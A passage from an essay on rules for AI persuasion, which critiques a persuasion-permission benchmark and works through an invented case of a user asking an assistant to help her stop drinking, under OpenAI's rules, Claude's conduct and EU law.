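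The test can't show how well models handle permission to persuade. It has fewer than three conversations per clause on average, and Guo and Wolfe give no separate figure for persuasion. They warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the test doesn't weight cases by importance. Writing three haikus when the developer allowed one counts against a model as much as manipulating someone. The conversations are also short and ordinary, whereas an assistant would most likely take weeks to induce a user's request for persuasion.

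A better test would use pairs of conversations that differ only in whether the user asks to be persuaded. A model that follows the rules should argue when asked, hold back otherwise, and stop if the user withdraws permission partway through. Researchers could run this test on thousands of simulated users fairly cheaply. Testing whether a model induces users to make such requests would take longer and need real people.

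### "Help me stop wanting to drink"

Nora, an invented user, drinks a bottle of wine most evenings and writes to an assistant, "Help me stop wanting to drink." She has told it that she tried twice before, once with a support group, so her wish clearly predates the conversation.

Under any of these rules, the assistant should first warn her, even though she didn't ask, that people who drink heavily every day can have seizures if they stop suddenly, so she should talk to a doctor before she cuts down sharply. The doctor may also offer naltrexone, a drug that makes drinking less rewarding for many people.

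A strict reading of OpenAI's 2024 default would let the assistant give her this information but not try to weaken her desire for wine. The assistant would then protect a preference she is trying to get rid of. An influence penalty measured from inaction would have the same effect unless it exempted requested changes. Her case is fairly safe to exempt, since her earlier attempts are evidence that the assistant didn't give her the idea.

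Under OpenAI's later rules, her explicit request allows the assistant to argue with her, encourage her and help her plan. Claude could do the same. If she has mentioned that her son once found her asleep on the stairs, Claude could remind her of that when she wavers, because it is true and relevant. It shouldn't exaggerate how frightened he was. If she then starts talking to Claude every evening at the hour she used to open a bottle, she would probably endorse that on reflection, at least for a few months. Claude should still encourage her to go back to the group, whose members will notice if she stops coming.

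European law forbids none of this. It might not forbid an app that influenced Nora through hidden suggestion, as long as significant harm was unlikely. If the app's method led her to stop overnight and she had a seizure, the ban could apply, and her consent to the method might not protect the company from it. Recital 29 protects treatment that follows medical standards, but a consumer app doesn't count as treatment just because it benefits people.

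If users can set permissions by topic and method, Nora could allow arguments and reminders about drinking but exclude shame. Suppose the assistant then notices that she drinks most after seeing her sister. Her permission covers pointing this out but not encouraging her to see less of her sister, so the assistant should ask before going further. It could also teach her to keep no wine in the house, have something else ready at six o'clock and tell a friend what she is doing. These self-nudges would reduce her drinking before they reduced her wish to drink, which might take months to fade.

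Suppose a user tells her assistant to refuse if she asks it to buy alcohol, and later asks it to order two bottles. Under OpenAI's order of authority, her later message overrides the earlier one. The assistant can remind her of what she said and ask what has happened, but it should place the order if she insists. An app whose developer had ruled out buying alcohol would protect her better, provided she knew about that rule when she chose the app and could leave it when she wanted to.
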